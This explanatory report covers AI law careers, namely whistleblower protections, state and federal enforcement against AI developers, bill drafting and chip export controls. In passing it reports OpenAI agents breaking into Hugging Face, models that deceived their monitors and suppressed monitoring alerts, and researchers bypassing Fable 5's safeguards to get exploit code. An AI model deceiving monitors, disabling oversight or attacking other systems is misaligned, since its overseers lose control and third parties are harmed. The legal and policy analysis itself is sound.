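**California.** SB 53 was the first California law to protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. But the danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve certain weapons, an unsupervised crime by the model, or loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to one person. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, would have struggled to show that it threatened $1 billion in damage.

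The act is also unclear about which employees it covers. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the team that deals with catastrophic risk. Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models for dangers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the legislature removed contractors from the bill late in the process. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with billions in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it far more.

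Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. In January 2024, a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million for having clients sign agreements that violated it. A report about a safety problem is covered only if the company may have misled investors about the problem. Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018).

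The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives matters in AI because couples often work in the same industry. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office has taken anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. But workers enforce their rights through national courts, and an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably find it hard to enforce those rights against an American employer.

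The United States has no federal whistleblower statute written for AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring them to show 50 deaths. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

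In June 2026, the act's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed that bill, but in the Senate it had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original act then. A lawyer advising a client today should therefore rely on state law and the securities statutes.

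### A safety engineer asks for help

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to test whether the final version of every model can help with biological weapons. A safety engineer in San Francisco discovers that the company tested a version from six weeks before release and publicly reported the results as if they came from the final model.

An engineer at an AI developer should make the first call to a lawyer from a personal phone, off the company's network. The lawyer checks that their firm doesn't represent the developer. Privilege normally protects the conversation even if the engineer never hires the lawyer. Many lawyers use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for these conversations. Its disappearing messages are risky because a person who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve evidence, and an employer may treat deleted messages as a sign of guilt.

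The engineer can keep their own contract, stock agreements and performance reviews, but taking test logs is much riskier. Courts sometimes excuse an employee who took a few documents that were necessary for a report, but rarely one who copied whole folders. A cautious lawyer would tell the engineer not to download anything yet, and to write down from memory what the logs show, where the company stores them and who has seen them, so that an investigator can demand the originals. The engineer also shouldn't secretly record meetings, since recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is a crime in California.

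The lawyer can present the skipped test and the report as suspected violations of SB 53, because skipping the test broke the company's own framework and the report may mislead the public. This claim doesn't require the engineer to predict a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 then protects the engineer even if a court reads SB 53's definition of safety staff narrowly. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but doesn't have to be right.

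**Where to report.** The lawyer would compare four options:

- **The company.** SB 53 makes large developers run an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month and inform directors every quarter. An officer whom the report accuses doesn't receive those updates, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Anonymity may mean little if only four people have seen the logs.
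- **The attorney general.** This office can enforce SB 53, and California law doesn't require the engineer to complain internally first. If the company repeated the false claim to investors, the engineer can also go to the SEC.
- **Congress.** Members can ask questions in public but can't order a new test. California protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry, but an informal chat with a congressional aide is less certain.
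- **The press.** Publicity can work fastest, as it did for Kokotajlo, but American law gives a private employee almost no protection for leaking confidential information.

An internal report can be correct and still not lead the company to fix the problem. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was testing its newest models without proper monitoring. The executives replied that slower testing would delay the release, according to a letter from House Democrats described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

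In this example, the lawyer would probably suggest that the engineer send a short written report to a manager with authority over testing, then report to the attorney general if the company didn't quickly correct its public statement. The report to the manager would also prove that the company knew about the complaint, which the engineer would need to show in a retaliation case. If the model had not yet been released and the danger looked serious, going to the attorney general at once would make more sense.

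**Negotiation.** Some clients just want to leave. Their lawyer asks for severance pay, a later deadline for exercising share options, and the same chance to sell shares that current staff have. The lawyer also checks that the exit agreement leaves the client free to talk to regulators and collect a whistleblower award. The company will usually want a promise not to sue, and may offer more money to get it.

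Suppose the company fires the engineer a month after the report and blames poor performance. To win a retaliation claim under California law, the engineer has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. That is hard if the company has no earlier record of bad work, but much easier if the engineer downloaded 3,000 files. The engineer could claim lost pay and shares, and California's *SB 53* lets a court award legal fees to a successful plaintiff.

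The engineer would generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, but only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department. The employment contract may also require the engineer to arbitrate the California claims privately, where the public learns little about the safety problem.

### What happened in the recent cases?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. Balesni said the company had fired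 them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why that justified dismissal.

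Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and doubted there should be one. The researchers might therefore have been safer taking their concerns to the attorney general, if they suspected a violation or a catastrophic danger. That is awkward for AI safety because nonprofit evaluators often understand these models better than state officials do.

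Other disputes depend on the employer's motive. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation.

In June, Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, says a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leadership. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. That wording has a legal purpose, since it turns a general worry about AI into a report of illegal conduct. Kim was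 fired before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on older law.

Jacob Coxon avoided most of these problems by resigning. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a warning on X that drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. A former employee who warns about AI in general terms, without revealing confidential information, doesn't need the protection of a whistleblower statute, provided they didn't agree not to criticise the company when they left. A lawyer can check exit documents for such a promise before the employee signs them.

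### Who does this work, and who pays for it?

Most of these lawyers work at small firms that represent employees of all kinds, or at firms that specialise in whistleblowers. Frontier developers employ only thousands of people, so few firms could survive on AI clients alone. A junior lawyer would spend much more time on unpaid wages, discrimination and health-care fraud than on AI cases. That experience is useful because an AI researcher's retaliation claim depends on the same kinds of evidence as a nurse's.

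Several nonprofits also help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative specialises in people who work at AI companies. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and the Government Accountability Project take cases from many industries. The National Whistleblower Center has a tool for finding a lawyer. Some lawyers volunteer, as the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig did when he represented the "Right to Warn" group.

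How lawyers are paid affects which clients they can take. In a retaliation case, the firm may take a share of the winnings or recover its fees from the employer. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If the safety engineer's report led to a $20 million penalty for misleading investors, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million, and the lawyer would take a share. Such awards often take years, and the National Whistleblower Center is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays".

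SB 53 has no award scheme, so the engineer would receive nothing even if the attorney general won the maximum $1 million penalty over the skipped test. An engineer who still has a job and only wants to know whether to report has no damages to share with a lawyer. Ten hours of advice at $600 an hour would cost $6,000, which a senior researcher can probably afford but a junior contractor may not be able to. Donations and volunteers can help most at this stage, because good advice before the first report can prevent mistakes that give an employer an excuse to fire the employee.

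## How do government lawyers write and enforce AI rules?

An engineer's report to an attorney general can start an investigation of a company, and government lawyers can then make the company hand over its records before anyone sues. Four kinds of authority handle most of these investigations into AI, and three of them rely mainly on laws older than modern AI.

### What can each authority do?

| Authority | What it can demand | What it can forbid | What it can fine |
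|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Documents and testimony, by subpoena or a similar order | Unlawful business practices, if a judge agrees | An amount per violation, set by a judge |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The same, plus reports from a whole industry | Unfair or deceptive practices | Usually nothing for a first offence; more than $50,000 for each violation of an earlier order |
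| EU data protection authority | Any information it needs, and access to premises | Use of personal data, by its own order | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to the model itself, including source code | Sale of a general-purpose model in the EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The size of the fine an attorney general can win depends on how a judge counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. A California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each misleading communication in its marketing of pelvic implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a total of about $302 million. Old consumer law can cost a developer far more than SB 53, even though SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

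The FTC can study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency's priorities change with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

Data protection authorities can act fastest, because they don't need a judge's permission to stop a company from using personal data. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

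Of the four, only the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has statutory power to test a frontier model. The Commission, not the office's lawyers, formally decides on fines.

### One case from complaint to monitoring

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software often matched innocent customers to photos of suspects, and staff followed these customers around the store or accused them in front of others. Some complained to the company. In July 2020, Reuters reported that Rite Aid had cameras with this software in about 200 stores, and the company switched the system off.

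FTC investigations are confidential, but they follow a standard course. Staff lawyers send a civil investigative demand, which lists the documents and answers they want. The company's lawyers try to narrow it, arguing over date ranges and whose emails to search. A company that still objects can ask the commissioners to cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In a case like the one against Rite Aid, the most valuable documents are accuracy tests. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it.

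In the negotiations that follow, staff normally show the company a draft complaint and a proposed order. The FTC had extra leverage over Rite Aid because the company was already under a 2010 data security order, which the FTC said Rite Aid had violated.

The FTC sued Rite Aid in December 2023 and filed an agreed settlement the same day, as it often does. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. It had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier and paid no fine. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. A similar term could require a frontier developer to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

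The order also required regular outside assessments of Rite Aid's data security and a yearly certification from its chief executive. FTC lawyers would have to read both and follow up. Such orders usually last 20 years. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in eight separate state courts, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September.

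The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and marketed it as safe, while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

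State lawyers developed this approach against social media companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion. Newsroom America says the same approach won $942 million from Meta, but that figure may refer to a different case. The group suing OpenAI is still small compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

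OpenAI replied that it has built protections for different ages that many competitors lack, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it released in August. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, concerns dangers to the public as well as to users. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that he now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

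Bonta makes two main claims. He says OpenAI engaged in deception by promising safety while it developed models that deceived their monitors and attacked other companies, and created a public nuisance because those models endanger infrastructure and institutions. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

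The deception claim looks easier to prove than the public nuisance claim. The state's lawyers can compare OpenAI's public promises with its internal records and argue about the differences, as they would in a case against a car maker. For public nuisance, they have to persuade a judge that an old doctrine covers the training of software, and courts in the opioid cases disagreed about how far the doctrine extends.

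OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help against the nuisance claim, where a court may ask whether the company's conduct was reasonable, but it is no defense to a claim that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

Boone notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If the state wins partly on such evidence, lawyers at other developers will have a reason to publish less. SB 53's reporting duties reduce this problem by making some disclosures compulsory. State lawyers could also reward candour when they negotiate penalties.

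All ten state cases are at an early stage in December 2026.

Attorneys general can also take part in cases they did not bring. When Character.AI went bankrupt and put its assets up for sale, 42 of them objected to the transfer of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in November 2026. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the sale would break the company's privacy policy. Character.AI has since said it will transfer user data to the winning bidder, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The court still has to approve the sale.

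### A European fine on appeal

Winning a case may settle little if the company appeals. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from the internet and built a facial recognition service for police forces. In May 2022, Britain's privacy authority fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data.

Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine and the order. It accepted that the service monitored people in Britain, but ruled that British data protection law didn't apply because all the customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025, after more than three years of argument, a higher tribunal disagreed. It ruled that the authority could bring the case and sent it back to the first tribunal to decide Clearview's other objections.

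France, Greece and Italy each fined Clearview €20 million, but collecting money from a company with no office in Europe is difficult. Authorities have more leverage over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have offices and paying customers in Europe.

### How does a clause decide who is caught?

An enforcement lawyer's case often depends on a few words that another lawyer chose years earlier. A clause in a frontier AI statute normally has a definition, a threshold, a duty, a standard of proof and a consequence, and a company escapes liability if any one of them doesn't fit the facts.

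On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. One clause would let the government block a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe the conditions for blocking one. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test case for those conditions.

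| Part of the clause | Anthropic's draft | Would it cover OpenAI's agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | Yes |
| Threshold | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Probably not |
| Timing | The risk is foreseeable and imminent | Foreseeable, according to California; imminent is harder to show |
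| Duty | The Commerce Department must petition a federal court | Only if the department learns of the danger in time |
| Proof | The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or evaluators | The department would have to prove each disputed point |
| Consequence | An order blocking the model's release or use | None, unless every other part is satisfied |

Because a danger must be both "foreseeable" and "imminent", Commerce has to wait until the danger is close, by which time the model may already be in use. Changing "and" to "or" would let Commerce act months before an expected disaster.

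The proof standard matters just as much. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but judges still usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings. The draft's words "without deference" would remove that advantage, leaving a judge with no technical training to choose between Commerce's experts and the developer's. Hashim adds that the judge must consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

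The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, defines "critical safety incidents" differently. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of the four triggers need no injury or financial loss: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls outside a test, and loss of control over a model. On this reading, the Hugging Face attack would count. The author, who isn't a lawyer, also concludes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones.

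Thresholds based on size need the same care. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote a model statute in which one duty applies to services that averaged at least 25 million monthly users over the previous 12 months. An app with 40 million users for three months and 10 million for the other nine would stay below the threshold, with an average of 17.5 million. The clause also combines the users of similar services from companies under common control. Otherwise, a developer with 30 million users could avoid the duty by moving half of them to a subsidiary. A user threshold would still miss a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, but a threshold based on computing power would catch it.

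### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates disliked three parts of the draft in particular.

Its evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves as qualified. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. I think he's right about the incentive, because a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different evaluator the next year. The FRONTIER Act would require licences, and would require Congress's audit office to check every year that auditors remain independent of developers.

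The blocking clause, which would let the government halt a model, raises a harder problem. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says this power is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compares the power to the emergency orders that courts issue over workplace hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

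Anthropic has reason to fear abuse of government power. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export control law unprecedented and says it raises legal questions. To protect developers without requiring a full hearing first, a drafter could write a clause that lets Commerce block a model for a short period, such as ten days, after which the block expires unless a judge extends it.

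The preemption clause would have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but left laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could have blocked part of what California is now asking a judge to grant. Because the draft gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or models, only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

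Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He said the new version would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying they were copied from California's, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, conceding that the preemption clause had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Illinois could then keep its annual audits even if Congress required weaker ones, whereas it would probably have lost them under the leaked wording.

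Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. A committee lawyer could copy those provisions and leave out the rest.

### Who supplies the words?

In the US House of Representatives, the nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into statutory text. Committee lawyers decide what to request from the office and negotiate over the resulting text. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act took months of talks between Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wanted preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. The draft was 269 pages long, and its sponsors opened a public inbox for comments, according to the blog post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't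 Introduced Yet*.

Busy offices welcome text that is already drafted. Cimino says Anthropic wrote its draft because policymakers wanted to know what its published ideas would look like as a bill. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and Khan (2026) analysed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A lawyer at an advocacy group can draft bills or analyse proposals in the same way, and a short amendment that a committee lawyer can paste into a bill is often more useful than a long report.

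Outsiders can change a bill a great deal by proposing amendments. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI, originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Anthropic sent legislators a letter suggesting changes, including one to punish companies for catastrophes they cause instead of telling them in advance which precautions to take. The legislature adopted some of these ideas and reduced the standard to "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases, but the governor vetoed the bill.

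Companies know things that drafters don't, such as which tests are feasible, but they tend to propose what they already do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that modest state bills modelled on industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. A drafter who relies on developers for text will therefore probably get a law that holds developers to their current level of care but does little to raise it.

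Agency lawyers draft more slowly. They publish a proposed rule, read the comments, explain in writing why they accepted or rejected the main ones, then defend the final version in court. Colorado's attorney general is now going through this process with the rules on automated decisions. A comment that identifies an unclear word and offers a replacement is hard to ignore, because a judge may later ask why the agency kept the original.

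### How do lawyers get these jobs?

State attorneys general usually hire litigators for their consumer protection, privacy and antitrust units. Some hire new graduates, but a clerkship or a few years in a law firm helps. Knowledge of AI is rarely a formal requirement. The most important skills are writing precise document requests, questioning hostile witnesses and managing large amounts of evidence.

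Private lawyers can also work on these cases. States often hire outside firms, sometimes for a share of the money they recover. The eight states suing OpenAI share counsel. California's Supreme Court allows these contingency fees in public nuisance cases if government lawyers keep control of the litigation. A plaintiffs' firm can be a good place to work on state enforcement, and it usually pays better than the government.

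The House drafting office often hires recent graduates and trains them for years. Its lawyers must be willing to write bills they disagree with. Committee counsel work for one party and have more say over policy, but they can lose their jobs when a chair retires or an election changes the majority.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officers and technical specialists. It hires many of them as contract agents, generally for no more than six years, and normally requires EU citizenship. National governments also lend it experts. Its lawyers draft guidelines, negotiate codes of practice and prepare requests for information, working alongside the people who test models. For a European lawyer worried about catastrophic risk, few if any other public employers have legal power over so many frontier developers.

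Agencies struggle to hire technical staff because ordinary federal salaries are far lower than what a frontier developer offers a good engineer. The FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023 to give its lawyers technical help, and other agencies hire professors or consultants for single cases. An enforcement team without such help may not know which safety logs exist, so it may not ask for them. Lawyers who can follow a technical report are therefore more useful in government than their job descriptions suggest.

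### How much can one government lawyer decide?

An elected attorney general or the FTC's commissioners decide whether to sue a frontier developer, and they consider politics and budgets as well as the evidence. Line attorneys, who work on cases without supervising an office, don't make that decision, and the officials who do can drop a case that an attorney has worked on for two years.

Line attorneys have much more control over the facts that reach those people, because they usually write the first draft of the document request. In a case like California's, one lawyer might ask only for OpenAI's marketing and its records of the Hugging Face attack. Another might also ask for records of every time an agent disabled its monitoring in the past year, and for the emails in which staff discussed slowing down. The broader request could uncover dangers that nobody outside the company knows about.

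They also draft most of the settlement. A clause that requires "reasonable safeguards" gives the next lawyer little to enforce. It is much easier to check compliance if the clause requires an outside team to test each new model's containment before anyone uses it and to send the results to the state within ten days. The company's lawyers will resist the more specific clause, and the line attorney's supervisor has to decide whether it's worth a longer fight.

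## What do export control and national security lawyers do about AI?

Export control and national security lawyers mostly decide whether a company may send a chip, a file or a piece of software to a particular customer, apply for a licence if the company needs one, and keep records in case an investigator asks for them. The field also covers government orders to stop the release of an AI model. The US Commerce Department can sometimes block a release by letter, as it did in June 2026, while an attorney general usually needs a judge's order.

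### How do the export rules work?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. A lawyer starts by looking up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a number. The most powerful AI chips are under 3A090. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the number and the destination, so a chip that needs one for China may not need one for Canada.

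The lawyer then checks the end user. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and institutes, and exporters need a licence to send them even many goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The lawyer also checks the end use, because an ordinary server may need a licence if the exporter knows it will help to design missiles. BIS normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on an application, and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

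Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can also need a US licence if it was produced using American technology or in a factory that depends on that technology. A chip made in Taiwan and sold to China can therefore need a licence even if it never enters the United States.

An export can also happen inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export" to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US permanent residents are exempt, but an employer can be in breach if a Chinese engineer without that status opens a controlled design file in California.

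### Which chips need a licence?

BIS measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for China and several dozen other countries. They also need one for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. Some slower chips are also covered.

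Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for China. Since then, it has considered applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. The exporter must show, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. BIS often changes such conditions, sometimes by a letter to one company, so a careful lawyer checks them before each shipment.

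A broader Biden administration rule would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and controlled model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Renting chips to a foreign-owned customer

Suppose an American cloud company wants to rent 2,000 H200 chips in its Ohio data centre to a Singapore start-up whose parent company is in Shanghai.

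| Question | Document | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips controlled? | Manufacturer's classification letter | Yes |
| Will any hardware leave the country? | Equipment register; contract clause against moving it | No |
| Who ultimately owns the customer? | Ownership chart, checked against company registers | A Shanghai parent |
| Is any owner or user on a restricted list? | Screening report | No match |
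| What will the customer train? | Signed end-use statement | A shopping assistant |
| Will anyone receive controlled technology? | List of files and support staff the customer can reach | No, only a login |
| Can the deal go ahead? | Legal memo, kept for five years | Probably, with monitoring |

Most of this depends on where the chips are. If the start-up wanted the same servers in its own building in Singapore, the cloud company would need a licence because of the Shanghai parent. Renting them remotely is different. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). People who want the chip rules to slow Chinese AI will see this as a loophole. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act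 in January 2026 to close it, but the bill was still pending in June.

The lawyer still has to take the end-use statement seriously. BIS warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the customer will do so. A customer that won't describe its model, or that pays through an unrelated company, should therefore prompt more questions.

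The lawyer may also need to recheck the ownership chart. BIS issued a rule that treats companies at least half-owned by Entity List companies as listed too, then suspended it until 9 November 2026. That date has passed, so the lawyer has to check whether BIS extended the suspension.

### How did Commerce make Anthropic withdraw two models?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

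Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

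On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. DW reports that he kept the option of reimposing the controls.

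The order did produce a new safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the filter made the world only slightly safer.

### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

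Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, considered this basis at least plausible. Model weights fit the definition of technology well, but a user of Fable never receives them. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. It could also argue that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

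The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds both arguments weak. The order covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers. BIS has also said that potential access to technology isn't a release. The essay's closest comparison is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving it to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that a worldwide ban has no precedent under a rule aimed at particular countries' intelligence services.

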